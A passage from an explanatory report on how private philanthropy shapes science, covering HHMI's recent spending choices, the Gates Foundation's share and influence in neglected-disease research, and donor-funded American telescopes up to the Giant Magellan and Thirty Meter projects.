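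Fredrickson was right about the money and Panem about the elite. About a third of the investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 later joined the National Academy of Sciences, compared with 4 percent of the prize winners. Some of that gap may reflect favouritism, because new members are elected by existing ones, many of whom were HHMI investigators.

The private takeover did not happen, partly because HHMI built on NIH's work. HHMI's judges treated an NIH grant as a sign that a candidate could manage a laboratory. After appointment, investigators received about a third less from NIH than the comparison suggests they otherwise would have. HHMI's money therefore partly replaced public money, but NIH could give what it saved to other scientists. Panem's worry about oversight is harder to dismiss, since the public has no say in whom HHMI appoints.

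### Choices since 2024

HHMI spent $847 million on medical research in the year to August 2025, 5 percent more than the year before. Its spending on science education, fellowships and media fell by 40 percent, from $110 million to $66 million. HHMI records the full cost of a grant in the year it commits the money, so the drop mainly reflects fewer new commitments. Payments to existing recipients may have fallen less.

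That same year, NIH funded a much smaller proportion of applications. HHMI's total expenses still stayed at about $1.05 billion, although its investments returned $3.1 billion. It could probably have afforded an emergency programme for scientists who had lost federal money.

Such a programme would have had to be very selective. One percent of NIH's annual awards is $330 million, nearly a third of what HHMI spends in a year, so HHMI would have to double its spending to make up for an NIH cut of just over 3 percent. The drop in education and fellowship funding doesn't necessarily mean less support for young scientists overall, since NIH (2026) has announced a record number of grants to early-career investigators.

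HHMI has become less definite about when it will appoint more investigators. In 2024 it was choosing a new group every three years, so the next would have been due in 2027. By March 2026 it promised only that the next competition would open "within 5 years". It may be waiting to see what happens to federal funding, on which its host universities depend, or it may want a smaller programme. It already supports fewer investigators than in 2014, when it had about 350.

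HHMI has also started to choose a research direction itself. In its 2024 financial year it announced AI@HHMI, a plan to spend $500 million over ten years on using AI at every stage of research. Janelia, HHMI's research campus in Virginia, intends to hire AI scientists and form teams for problems that ordinary university laboratories can't handle, according to *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, an online profile. At about $50 million a year, the plan costs slightly more than the 26 investigators appointed in 2024. Unlike those investigators, who can decide whether to use AI, the scientists hired under AI@HHMI will join a programme whose main method HHMI has already chosen.

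## The Gates Foundation and research on neglected diseases

The Gates Foundation is an American charity that Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates set up in 2000 with part of their Microsoft fortune. Among other things, it funds research on neglected diseases, which are infections such as malaria, tuberculosis and sleeping sickness that mostly affect people who can't afford new medicines. In 2023 it paid for 19 percent of this research and NIH paid for 44 percent, despite the foundation's reputation for dominating the field. It has more say over the field's direction than its share suggests, particularly over which products reach large trials.

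### Why companies leave these diseases alone

A company will usually lose money on a new drug for poor patients, even if there are millions of them. Its expected revenue is the chance that the drug succeeds, multiplied by the number of courses of treatment it would sell and the price of each. Devpolicy Blog's *A not-for-profit medicine development model to address global health inequities* (2026) puts the cost of bringing one medicine to market at more than $1 billion, over 10 to 15 years.

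Suppose each candidate drug costs $100 million to develop and one in ten succeeds, so a success costs $1 billion on average. A successful drug then reaches a million patients a year for ten years. Each course costs $2 to make, and the patients' governments can pay $5 for it. The last column gives the price at which the company would break even.

| | Price governments can pay | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
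| Price per course | $5 | $102 |
| Left after manufacturing | $3 | $100 |
| Ten years' revenue after manufacturing, if the drug succeeds | $30m | $1,000m |
| Expected value at a 1 in 10 chance | $3m | $100m |
| Development cost per candidate | $100m | $100m |

At $5 a course, the company expects to recover 3 cents of every dollar it spends on development. The true return would be lower, because the company spends the money years before the first sale and could have invested it elsewhere.

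Higher prices reduce the number of patients needed to recover an investment. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* compares a patented hepatitis C drug that cost $11,000 with a non-profit's alternative that sold in Malaysia for less than $300. At $11,000 per patient, sales to fewer than 100,000 patients would repay $1 billion.

None of this measures what the drug is worth to the people who take it. PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa* (2026) cites an estimate that each dollar of health research yields $405 in benefits to society. PATH is a non-profit that develops health products and campaigns for more such research, so it has an interest in a high number. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, each dollar would still yield about $40 in benefits to society, and a company could collect hardly any of that. This is an unusually clear market failure. Devpolicy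 Blog counts only 13 medicines for neglected diseases, malaria or tuberculosis among the more than 1,000 new chemical medicines that American regulators have approved since 2008.

Companies sometimes won't even make a drug that already exists. In the late 1990s, doctors still treated sleeping sickness, a parasitic infection that usually kills untreated patients, with an arsenic compound that killed about one patient in 20. Anderson (2026) writes in *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* that a safer drug was available until 1995, when its manufacturer stopped making it because it earned no profit.

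Companies return to research on a neglected disease when richer people start to catch it. Dengue, a mosquito-borne fever, has spread to several high-income countries. Companies spent $152 million on dengue research between 2021 and 2023, more than in the twelve years from 2007 to 2018, according to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025).

### Paying for trials or paying for results

A product development partnership is a non-profit that manages the development of a drug, vaccine or test with public and charitable money. It usually has no laboratory and relies on companies for compounds, expertise and factories. The Medicines for Malaria Venture began in 1999 and the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) in 2003.

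DNDi's work on sleeping sickness shows how the division of labour works. In 2005 DNDi started searching the compound library of Sanofi, a French drug company. It found fexinidazole, which one of Sanofi's predecessors had discovered in 1978 but which nobody was developing. DNDi ran the clinical trials. Sanofi obtained approval for the drug, and now makes it and donates it to the World Health Organization (WHO), which distributes it. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered a second drug from DNDi and Sanofi, acoziborole, which cures the disease in a single dose.

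Sleeping sickness cases have fallen by 98 percent since 1999, according to a WHO announcement that allAfrica (2026) published. The new drugs explain only a little of the decline, because cases had already dropped below 1,000 a year by the time fexinidazole arrived in 2018. Screening and donations of older drugs caused most of it. The new drugs make treatment far safer and easier, and may help to eliminate the disease.

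Under an advance purchase commitment, donors promise to buy a product, or to top up its price, if somebody succeeds in making it. In the example above, they would have to add $97 to the price of every course, or $970 million over ten years. With a one in ten chance of success, the expected payment is $97 million per candidate. A partnership would spend $100 million on every candidate, including the nine in ten that fail.

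The two methods therefore cost about the same on average and differ mainly in who bears the risk. Under a purchase commitment, companies accept the risk of failure only if they believe the donors will still be there and willing to pay a decade later. Governments can't easily promise this because they change too often.

The best-known commitment began in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to top up the price, in poor countries, of pneumococcal vaccines, which prevent a common form of pneumonia. The foundation gave $50 million, about 3 percent, but a few years earlier it had funded the working group that developed the idea at the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. The vaccines were already close to market, so the scheme is better evidence that such promises persuade companies to build factories than to start research.

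### Counting the research money

Most figures on who pays for neglected disease research come from G-FINDER, an annual survey by Impact Global Health, a non-profit formerly called Policy Cures Research. The survey's data begin in 2007. Funders, companies and research organisations report what they spent or received in their financial year, and the survey team converts the amounts to US dollars and adjusts them for inflation. The team combines all the companies' figures to keep each company's spending confidential.

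A disease is included only if it mainly affects people in low- and middle-income countries, new products are needed, and the commercial market is too small to attract companies. The team applies the same criteria to individual products. For example, it has removed dengue vaccines because they now have a market.

G-FINDER covers basic research, product development and some studies of newly approved products. It leaves out research on how to run health services, unless that research relates to a new product. It also leaves out health aid, the money for buying and delivering medicines, although the same governments and foundations often fund both research and aid.

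Funding totals from different editions of Policy Cures Research's survey are hard to compare. *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) gave $3.93 billion for 2022, while the next edition's figures imply $4.20 billion for the same year, largely because it used 2023 dollars. Changes in who answers the survey also affect the totals. Almost half of the apparent $60 million rise in malaria research funding in 2023 came from organisations that had not taken part before.

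The Gates Foundation pays for the G-FINDER survey, but Impact Global Health has still questioned the foundation's largest recent project in print, and the survey's figures don't show the foundation spending more than governments. Any bias more likely comes from the survey's scope. G-FINDER counts money for new products but leaves out research on delivering old ones, so it measures the kind of research that the foundation prefers.

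The survey recorded $4,170 million of research spending in 2023, almost $650 million less than at the 2018 peak.

| Funder, 2023 | US$ million | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 2,622 | 63% |
| – of which NIH | 1,827 | 44% |
| Philanthropy | 929 | 22% |
| – of which Gates Foundation | 775 | 19% |
| Companies | 619 | 15% |

NIH alone spends nearly twice as much on neglected disease research as all charities combined, including the Gates Foundation.

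The foundation's share of funding has hardly changed since the survey began. In the first results, which Moran and colleagues published in 2009, its share was about 18 percent for 2007 and NIH's was about 42 percent. Governments' combined share has since fallen, while companies' share has risen.

| Year | Governments | Philanthropy | Companies | Gates Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, as first published | 69% | 21% | 9% | 18% |
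| 2022 | 65% | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| 2023 | 63% | 22% | 15% | 19% |

The 63 percent from governments is a record low, partly because the foundation raised its spending by $125 million in one year, after three years of cuts. But governments had also been cutting their spending since it peaked in 2019, and by 2023 it was $580 million lower.

PATH reports that total spending fell by nearly $97 million in 2024, the third fall in a row. Companies spent $623 million that year, according to Swissinfo, about the same as in 2023 but well below their 2018 peak of $824 million.

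### Where the foundation comes first

The foundation's funding comes much closer to NIH's in some parts of the field than in others. Some shares below are approximate because they are calculated from yearly changes in the G-FINDER data. The partnership funding in the last row also appears in the rows for individual diseases.

| Area, 2023 | Total | Gates share | Largest funder |
|---|---|---|---|
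| HIV | $1,269m | About 10% | NIH |
| Tuberculosis | $806m | About 27% | NIH |
| Malaria | $690m | 26% | NIH, 29% |
| Product development partnerships | About $300m | Almost half | Gates Foundation |

Part of NIH's large lead comes from HIV research. Excluding that, NIH spent roughly $950 million on neglected diseases and the foundation about $640 million.

The foundation is the largest funder of the partnerships. It gave them about $145 million in 2023, while the British government, the next largest funder, gave $40 million. But the partnerships now receive only about 7 percent of the field's money. The foundation has cut its grants to them by almost three-quarters since 2008, and Anderson reports a further cut of nearly a quarter in 2024. It increasingly pays small biotechnology companies and its own research institute to develop products.

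In 2023, philanthropy provided about a sixth of the funding that G-FINDER could identify as going to clinical trials and later studies. Governments provided nearly half and companies most of the rest. The philanthropic share is smaller than one might expect, since late-stage trials cost a lot and companies have little reason to run them. Any special role the foundation has in late trials must therefore come from a few large funding decisions.

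Other funders have not always invested where the foundation has. The number of funders spending at least $10 million a year on malaria research fell from 15 in 2018 to 10 in 2023. NIH cut its spending on tuberculosis research for the fourth year in a row while the foundation increased its own by $61 million. General pressure on public budgets is a more likely explanation than crowding out, because NIH also cut its spending on HIV research, where the foundation plays a much smaller part.

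### The call to eradicate malaria

In October 2007 Bill and Melinda Gates told a meeting of malaria experts in Seattle that the world should aim to eradicate the disease. WHO had given up on that goal in 1969, after a campaign that cleared malaria from many countries but failed in most of tropical Africa. Since then most experts had aimed only to control the disease. Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, endorsed the new goal at the same meeting, and the international malaria partnership included eventual eradication in its global plan the following year.

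The goal of eradicating malaria changed which research questions mattered. Controlling the disease requires drugs and vaccines that keep people from falling ill. Eradication also requires ways to stop people without symptoms from infecting mosquitoes, and to clear the dormant liver parasites of *Plasmodium vivax*, a species that kills fewer people than the main African one. In 2011 a large group of malaria scientists published malERA, a research agenda along these lines. The Gates Foundation paid for the work.

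This is good evidence of the foundation's power to set the agenda, because few others were calling for eradication and the change followed quickly. But the foundation could not make governments commit to a date or a budget. In 2019 an expert group advising WHO supported eradication as a goal but declined to set a deadline, saying the available tools were not good enough. That same year a commission organised by the medical journal *The Lancet*, which also had funding from the foundation, thought 2050 was feasible.

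### The M72 tuberculosis vaccine

The foundation made its clearest difference with M72/AS01E, a vaccine that may protect adults and adolescents against tuberculosis of the lungs. The drug company GSK developed it with non-profit partners and tested it on about 3,500 adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia who were already infected but not ill. Over three years, 13 people in the vaccine group developed tuberculosis, compared with 26 in the placebo group. This suggests that the vaccine gives about 50 percent protection, but with so few cases the true figure could be from 2 to 74 percent.

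The next step was a much larger trial, which GSK did not want to pay for. In 2020 GSK licensed the vaccine to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a non-profit the foundation had set up to develop products itself. The final trial began in 2024 and will last five years, with 60 sites in seven countries. The foundation is expected to pay about $400 million and Wellcome up to $150 million.

Very probably nobody else would have run this trial at the time. The first results had been public since 2018, GSK had chosen not to go ahead alone, and no government had taken over. The $550 million for the trial is more than three times what the world spent on tuberculosis vaccine research in 2023. NIH could have afforded it only by making large cuts elsewhere.

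Impact Global Health calls M72 a "big bet" and thinks the money for it came from research on other diseases, since both foundations reduced their spending outside tuberculosis over two years. But in 2023 the Gates Foundation increased its funding for research on other diseases by about as much as its funding for tuberculosis research, so most of its cuts must have come in 2022. Some diseases also received little funding to begin with. Funding for research on trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, fell from $173,000 to nothing in 2023, mainly because NIH had stopped paying.

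Impact Global Health also estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that M72 will prove less effective than BCG, the century-old vaccine. This comparison seems mistaken. The organization describes the earlier M72 trial as a trial in children, although the participants were adults. BCG goes mainly to babies and protects adults poorly, so M72 would usually add to its protection instead of replacing it. The small number of cases in the earlier trial is a better reason to doubt M72's effectiveness.

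### The foundation's critics

The most famous complaint came from Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria programme. He wrote to Chan in late 2007 that the foundation's money was endangering independent thinking about malaria. He said leading scientists had become a "cartel", because their funding was linked and each had an interest in protecting the others' work. WHO needs independent experts to review evidence before it recommends a treatment, and Kochi said they were becoming hard to find. The *New York Times* published parts of his memo in February 2008.

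Kochi also accused the foundation of pushing WHO to recommend preventive malaria drugs for infants, on evidence he considered too weak. Tadataka Yamada, who led the foundation's global health work, replied that it encouraged outside review and did not hold scientists captive. In 2010, WHO recommended the treatment for parts of Africa, which could mean either that the evidence had been good enough or that the pressure had worked.

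His worry was reasonable whether or not he was right about this treatment. The foundation's grants to partnerships were then near their peak, almost four times the 2023 level. A scientist who needed that money had good reason not to criticise the foundation. NIH gave out more money, but through panels of scientists who had no stake in a particular product.

McCoy and colleagues (2009), writing in *The Lancet*, examined the foundation's global health grants from 1998 to 2007. The grants totalled $8.95 billion, and 20 organisations received 65 percent of that. International bodies such as Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, received 40 percent of the total, and 82 percent of the rest went to organisations based in the United States. Only $3.27 billion, just over a third of the total, was for research.

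The 82 percent is less damning when compared with what governments do. Devex's *90% of rich countries' global health R&D goes to domestic institutions* gives a higher figure for public money. Much of the expertise is also in rich countries, but that is partly because funders have spent money there in the past, and a foundation with no voters to satisfy is unusually free to do something different.

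A more basic criticism is that the foundation prefers inventing new products to delivering existing ones. Leroy and colleagues (2007) found that 97 percent of NIH and Gates Foundation research grants on child health were for new technologies. They estimated that these could prevent about 22 percent of child deaths, a third of what full use of existing technologies would prevent. Research on delivery can't fully replace research on new technologies, because the main obstacle to using existing treatments may be a shortage of nurses and money, which more research won't solve, and because parasites and bacteria eventually become resistant to old drugs. Still, if only 3 percent of grants study delivery, the balance is hard to defend.

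The foundation also pays for much of the information that people use to judge it. In 2007 it gave $105 million to found the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, which estimates how many people each disease kills or disables. The foundation promised another $279 million in 2017. A larger estimate makes research on a disease look like a better use of money, and IHME's estimates have sometimes differed widely from WHO's. For 2010, IHME estimated 1.24 million malaria deaths and WHO 655,000, mainly because IHME attributed many more adult deaths to the disease.

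There is little sign that the foundation dictates these estimates, and IHME publishes its results for others to examine. WHO agreed in 2018 to work with the institute on its estimates of disease burden. But a health ministry can't easily reproduce such complex models, and a government that distrusts them may have no equally detailed alternative. Paying for such a widely used dataset gives the foundation some power to set the agenda, even if it never interferes.

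The foundation has accepted part of the criticism. In 2022 it added outsiders to its board of trustees, which had consisted of the Gateses and, until 2021, the investor Warren Buffett. Mark Suzman, its chief executive, acknowledged in his 2023 annual letter that the foundation's money and contacts gave it influence that others lacked, and said it would keep using both. The new trustees make the foundation less dependent on its founders' judgement, but they don't answer to the patients or governments whose choices it affects.

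### Cuts to aid and cuts to research

American cuts since 2025 have hit health aid much harder than neglected disease research. The American aid agency, USAID, closed abruptly. In an interview with Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026), *How the Gates Foundation's CEO plans to shape its last 20 years*, Suzman blamed the aid cuts for what was almost certainly the first rise this century in preventable child deaths. Global development aid fell by 21 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to IHME figures that Medical Brief reports. The OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026) projects cuts of around 60 percent in aid for controlling malaria and tuberculosis.

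By contrast, USAID provided only about $62 million, or 1.5 percent, of research spending in 2023. Research depends mostly on NIH. In 2025 NIH told two large HIV vaccine consortia that it would not renew their funding, and it restricted grants in which American scientists pass money to partners abroad. But GHTC (2025), a coalition that lobbies for global health research, reported that draft spending bills in both houses of Congress largely rejected the proposed cuts to NIH and other agencies. Members of Congress have a reason to treat research more gently than aid, since most of the research money stays at American institutions.

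The foundation would become the largest funder of neglected disease research only if NIH cut its spending on it by about 58 percent from the 2023 level, which would leave the field much smaller. Gates has said of government cuts in general, "I am not capable of making up what the government cuts", and this applies to research too. Replacing NIH's spending on neglected disease research would take a fifth of the foundation's record $9 billion annual budget, on top of the research it already funds.

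Aid cuts also affect research indirectly, because aid pays for much of what research produces. In 2025, the United States withdrew support from Gavi, which supplies malaria vaccines. Gavi estimated that the resulting fall in vaccination could cause 19,000 deaths, according to Semafor's *US aid cuts threaten global malaria fight* (2026). A company that sees donors abandon one vaccine will expect to sell less of the next and will trust advance purchase commitments less.

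The partnerships are more exposed to aid cuts than university laboratories are, because several European governments fund them from aid budgets. Britain increased its grants to them by 55 percent in 2024 but is cutting total aid to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027. DNDi reduced its research spending by 23 percent in 2025. At a health conference in Berlin in 2026, Veronika von Messling of Germany's research ministry called the partnerships "an amazingly good deal" but warned that good work would no longer guarantee them funding. But Peter Beyer, of a partnership that develops antibiotics, told Swissinfo that his organisation did not fear going under, and the grants of the three Geneva partnerships are fixed for the next five years.

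### Closing in 2045

In 2025 the foundation announced that it would spend $200 billion over 20 years and close in 2045. It had previously planned to continue for some time after its founders' deaths. The new plan averages $10 billion a year, only a little more than the foundation's current budget, and most of that will not go to research. The $775 million it spent on neglected disease research in 2023 would be less than a tenth of that yearly average.

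Because the foundation has a closing date, it no longer needs to preserve its endowment and can spend all of it. Suzman says its influence has never been greater, but he regrets that this is because governments have withdrawn. He has narrowed its work to three aims, one of which includes eradicating malaria and polio and making tuberculosis and HIV manageable.

The closing date will start to affect research long before 2045. Assuming a medicine takes 10 to 15 years to develop, a new project would have to start by some time between 2030 and 2035 for the foundation to expect to fund it through to approval. Projects that start later would need another funder for the last and most expensive trials. The foundation also can't credibly promise to buy a vaccine that might not exist until 2046, unless it sets the money aside in a separate organisation. Wellcome, which plans to preserve its endowment,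 could still make such a promise, but in 2023 it spent only about a seventh as much on neglected disease research as the Gates Foundation did.

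## Private money and large American telescopes

Private donors have paid for most of the largest optical (visible-light) telescopes in the United States since the 1880s. They continued after 1950, when the federal government created the National Science Foundation (NSF), later the main public funder of ground-based astronomy. McCray (2003), in *The Contentious Role of a National Observatory*, reports that in 2001 private institutions still controlled more than 75 percent of the light-collecting area available to American astronomers.

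Wellcome, HHMI and the Gates Foundation gained their influence while providing a minority of their fields' money. Telescope donors supplied most of the equipment but let the universities and research institutes that received it decide how to use it. Donors probably cannot keep supplying most of the equipment, because the next telescopes cost billions of dollars each.

### From Lick to Magellan

The amounts below are in the money of the time.

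| Telescope | First used | Main donors | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lick, 36-inch lens | 1888 | James Lick, a property investor | $700,000 |
| Yerkes, 40-inch lens | 1897 | Charles Yerkes, a streetcar owner | Nearly $300,000 |
| Mount Wilson, 100-inch mirror | 1917 | John Hooker, a businessman, and the Carnegie Institution | $45,000 from Hooker for the mirror; Carnegie paid most of the rest |
| Palomar, 200-inch mirror | 1948 | A Rockefeller charity | $6 million |
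| Keck, two 10-metre mirrors | 1992 and 1996 | W. M. Keck Foundation | $70 million for the first, about $140 million for both |
| Magellan, two 6.5-metre mirrors | 2000 and 2002 | The Carnegie Institution, four universities and their donors | About $70 million for both |

McCray credits Rockefeller with funding Mount Wilson as well as Palomar, but the Mount Wilson credit seems to be a mistake. George Ellery Hale raised the money for Yerkes, Mount Wilson and Palomar, so the early pattern of private funding owed a good deal to one very persuasive astronomer.

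A telescope suits a donor better than most research does because it is a single object with a single price, it can carry the donor's name, and it lasts. Lick is buried under the telescope he funded. The 200-inch remained the most powerful productive telescope in the world until Keck opened in 1992, according to Nautilus' *The Billion Dollar Telescope Race*. The Soviet Union built a larger one in the 1970s, but its mirror cracked under its own weight. If the $6 million given for the 200-inch in 1928 had gone to cell biology, it would have paid for salaries and supplies, and few people would have remembered the donor by 1992.

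The university or institute that owns the telescope gets control over observing time. If bad weather and repairs take a quarter of the year's nights, about 270 are left, and a university with a tenth of the telescope has 27 good nights to give its own astronomers every year for decades. They don't need an outside committee's approval to spend several of those nights on a project that is unlikely to succeed. Palomar, Mount Wilson and Lick, all in California, gave most of their time to their own staff and some to a few visitors, so ambitious astronomers had a good reason to take jobs there.

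Donors therefore paid for a large share of the telescopes but had little influence over the astronomy. The Keck Foundation's gift, for example, let Caltech and the University of California choose which galaxies to observe, without giving the foundation a say.

### The quarrel over Kitt Peak

NSF began building a national optical observatory at Kitt Peak in Arizona in 1958. Any astronomer could apply for time there, and reviewers picked the best proposals. AURA, a consortium of universities, managed it and from 1965 also ran a counterpart in Chile.

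McCray tells the history of the next twenty years through two former Harvard classmates. Leo Goldberg, who had worked in departments without large telescopes, wanted the national observatory to match or beat the private ones. Jesse Greenstein ran astronomy at Caltech and had ample time on the 200-inch telescope. He thought the best observatories should get the money, a policy he called "the benevolent dictatorship of the elite".

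Greenstein had some reason to be alarmed. By the end of the 1960s NSF was spending over $10 million a year on national optical facilities, far more than on astronomy at universities. The Carnegie Institution had hoped the Ford Foundation would pay for a southern copy of the 200-inch telescope. Ford instead gave $5 million toward a 4-metre telescope at the national observatory in Chile, and NSF matched it. Caltech had also closed its own particle accelerator in 1969, as its physicists moved to national laboratories, and Greenstein did not want the same to happen to astronomy.

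*National Observatories* (Howard 2004), a letter from a former head of NSF's astronomy division, adds that NSF's influence over the money partly caused the tension.

In 1974 Greenstein became chair of AURA's board, which made him Goldberg's superior. Goldberg, by then director of Kitt Peak, was encouraging plans for a 25-metre telescope with about 25 times the light-collecting area of the 200-inch. Greenstein attacked the plans. AURA declined to extend Goldberg's appointment past the age of 65 and wrote in its new mission statement that the national observatory should not dominate the private ones. The private observatories thus kept their lead partly by influencing how the national one was run.

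The project shrank to 15 metres. Then in 1984 the Keck Foundation gave Caltech its $70 million, and Greenstein told the New York Times that the new telescope would see far beyond the Hubble Space Telescope at a fraction of the cost. Edward Boland, who chaired the House committee that approved NSF's budget, was furious. Congress had already spent $1.175 billion on Hubble, which had not yet launched. He raised the article at NSF's budget hearing in February 1985, and nobody from NSF dared to mention the 15-metre telescope, which AURA dropped within two years.

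This looks like crowding out, and the evidence is unusually direct, because the politician in charge of the money cited the private telescope as the reason for his irritation. The Keck gift probably ended the public project, but the project was already weak and might have failed anyway. Its partners, the Universities of California and Arizona, had telescopes of their own in mind, and in 1982 Goldberg predicted that Congress would never pay $100 million for a national telescope once private ones had funding.

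In 1990 Congress approved the first money for Gemini, a pair of 8-metre telescopes in which the United States had a half share. That share amounted to a little over a quarter of the light-collecting area of the telescope AURA had given up.

### Running costs and public nights

A gift usually pays to build a telescope, but the owner then has to pay for staff, electricity and repairs for as long as it is in use. The cameras and spectrographs (instruments that split light into its colours) also need replacing every decade or so. Donors find these expenses less attractive than a new telescope.

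If a telescope costs $2 billion to build and 5 percent of that, or $100 million, to run each year, its running costs will add up to the construction cost after 20 years. An endowment that paid out 5 percent a year would need another $2 billion to cover them, so a donor who wanted to fund the telescope permanently would have to give $4 billion, twice the construction cost.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid for much of the construction of the Allen Telescope Array in California, but its operation relied partly on funding from the National Science Foundation and the state. When that funding fell in 2011, the array stopped observing for several months.

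Some donors do help with running costs. The Cynthia and George Mitchell Foundation's *Telescopes are seeing farther than ever before. What's philanthropy's role?* describes such gifts as increasingly important to one observatory's budget and instruments, though the foundation itself donates to telescopes. These smaller gifts rarely cover a full operating budget.

Federal money filled part of the gap. McCray notes that by 2003 private observatories such as Keck were admitting some outside astronomers in return for more NSF support. Under the Telescope System Instrumentation Program, which began in the early 2000s, NSF helped pay for a new instrument, and the observatory gave observing time to the public in return.

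The terms varied. In a hypothetical trade where NSF pays $5 million for a spectrograph and both sides value a night of telescope time at $50,000, the observatory owes 100 nights, perhaps 20 a year for five years. Astronomers from any university can compete for those nights. The owner keeps the other 345 nights each year and can use the new spectrograph on them too.

This arrangement gives NSF time on a 10-metre telescope without having to build one, and gives the owner equipment that donors are reluctant to buy. The public share in the example is only 5 percent, and it ends once the observatory has provided the nights it owes. NSF would have to keep buying instruments to retain access.

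### Why the state leads in radio and space

*National Observatories* (McCray 2004) points out that donors kept giving to optical astronomy after federal money arrived, unlike in nuclear physics and many other fields. Within astronomy, the pattern didn't extend to radio telescopes or satellites.

Cost is a good explanation for the limited role of private donors in space telescopes, but a weaker one for radio telescopes. By early 1985 Hubble had cost nearly 17 times as much as the first Keck gift. In the early 1970s the Very Large Array, a national radio observatory in New Mexico, was estimated to cost at least $60 million, or roughly $150 million in 1984 prices. That is about twice the first Keck gift, a large sum but one that several donors could have afforded together.

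Military interest helped both fields. Radio astronomy grew quickly out of radar research after the war, and the US Navy paid for early university work. Goldberg and Greenstein tried to observe from captured German V2 rockets, which no private observatory could have launched. The armed forces had much less use for a better view of distant galaxies, although the Air Force ran a solar observatory.

Institutions were probably the main reason radio astronomy differed from optical astronomy. Optical astronomy had rich observatories with long-standing patrons before NSF existed, and their directors saw a national centre as a rival. Radio astronomy had few such institutions, and McCray says most American radio astronomers gradually accepted shared federal facilities in the 1950s. A donor who wanted to build a large radio telescope would also have had fewer obvious places to give the money.

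The division was never complete. NSF and the Department of Energy funded the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, an optical observatory that repeatedly photographs the southern sky. But the software developer Charles Simonyi and Bill Gates also gave $30 million early on, mostly for the mirrors, and its telescope carries Simonyi's name.

### Two giant telescopes and one federal budget

Two American-led groups want to build telescopes far larger than Keck, but neither telescope is close to opening. The Giant Magellan Telescope (GMT), at Las Campanas in Chile, will combine seven mirrors into a surface 25.4 metres across. The Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT) is meant for Mauna Kea in Hawaii, where many Native Hawaiians oppose it. Inside Philanthropy's *The Philanthropy of Stargazing* (2014) announced a new golden age of such projects.

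In 2003 McCray put the price of a future giant telescope at close to $1 billion or more. When the TMT project first tried to start construction in 2015, the usual figure was $1.4 billion. By June 2025 it was $3 billion, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Science Foundation defunds long-stalled, controversial Thirty Meter Telescope* (2025). The Mitchell Foundation, a GMT donor, puts GMT's cost at $2 billion, which may already be too low.

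At these prices, one gift can no longer pay for most of a telescope, as it once could. The $70 million for the first Keck telescope would be about $215 million in 2025 prices, so GMT costs at least nine times as much and TMT about 14 times. The $200 million that the Moore Foundation promised TMT in 2007 would now cover 7 percent of the cost. Matt Mountain, then director of Gemini, anticipated this when he said in Physics Today's *Astronomy foes join forces to build giant telescope* that only NSF had "pockets deep enough" to be a substantial partner.

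GMT has done better at raising money. It had about $600 million in late 2019, according to Overbye (2019), and more than $1 billion by April 2026. At that pace it would reach $2 billion in about 2040. The McDonald Observatory's *Giant Magellan Telescope Advances to National Science Foundation Final Design Phase* (2025) calls the money private, but GMT's partners include state universities and foreign public institutions, so some of it is state or foreign government money.

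Both projects therefore asked NSF for help. In February 2024, NSF's governing board capped NSF's contribution to building one or both at $1.6 billion and said NSF would probably have to choose between them, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). An outside panel then assessed both projects, and NSF's *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024) also considered how supporting them would affect NSF's finances. AURA (2024), which backed both, welcomed the findings and said the panel had found both projects ready for NSF's final design phase once the parties agreed on governance. That phase produces the full construction plan a project needs before it can get federal money to build.

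On 30 May 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) chose the Giant Magellan Telescope over the Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT). Physics World reported that the Trump administration wanted to cut NSF's budget from $9 billion to $3.9 billion, which left enough money for only one telescope. NSF cited the "unaffordability" of two (Hawaiʻi Public Radio, 2025). TMT lost its chance at $1.6 billion that its officials had called essential (Aloha State Daily, *Who killed TMT*, 2025). Liu, TMT's project manager, called the reasoning "opaque" and pointed to language from Senate appropriators that supported TMT.

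GMT entered the final design phase on 12 June 2025, but it has no promise of construction money. AIP's *The Week of June 2, 2025* (2025) noted that NSF had not even committed to requesting any. GMT's president, Daniel Jaffe, hopes to finish the design by mid-2027 and begin full construction in fiscal 2028, according to Space.com's *This giant telescope could discover habitable exoplanets and secrets of our universe*. That schedule may be optimistic, since Congress's auditor found delays of up to 27 months in NSF's existing construction projects (GAO, 2026). Physics World described GMT as 40 percent complete, but Jaffe said only that 40 percent of its components were in fabrication or assembly.

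TMT meanwhile looked for a new site and new partners. In July 2026 Spain offered up to €1 billion if the telescope moved to the Canary Islands, with €400 million in direct construction funding and the rest in loans. *TMT Doubles Down On Mauna Kea, Declines Spain's $1B Proposal* (Dayton, 2026) reported that the partners could not agree on the financing and declined. The direct funding would have covered only about 15 percent of TMT's cost, and the loans would have had to be repaid.

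On 19 November the University of Hawaii's regents decided to favour the reuse of old observatory sites on Mauna Kea over undisturbed ground. This gives TMT a possible new route to construction, though Dayton (2026) warned in *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents’ Vote* that it could also start new protests. Since 2015, TMT has paid $6.4 million in rent for land it has never been able to use properly (University of Hawaiʻi News, *UH regents amend Maunakea Master Plan to prioritize reuse of observatory sites*, 2026). The university has now agreed to reduce or suspend the rent.

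Two weeks later NSF changed its mind and moved TMT into the final design phase as well. The project must pass quarterly checks on its finances, governance and site, and even a successful final review would not guarantee construction, according to EconoTimes' *NSF Advances Thirty-Meter Telescope Project to Final Design Phase*. TMT is not asking NSF for money now, but it will presumably have to later unless other partners supply what it once needed from NSF.

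If NSF does help pay for the telescopes, it will want observing time on them. McCray (2013) wrote that neither telescope was planned as a publicly accessible facility. In 2021 the National Academies' once-a-decade survey of astronomy recommended that NSF secure at least a quarter of the time on each. If NSF contributed $1.6 billion, it would be paying for more than half of TMT, and the private owners could hardly keep most of the observing time.

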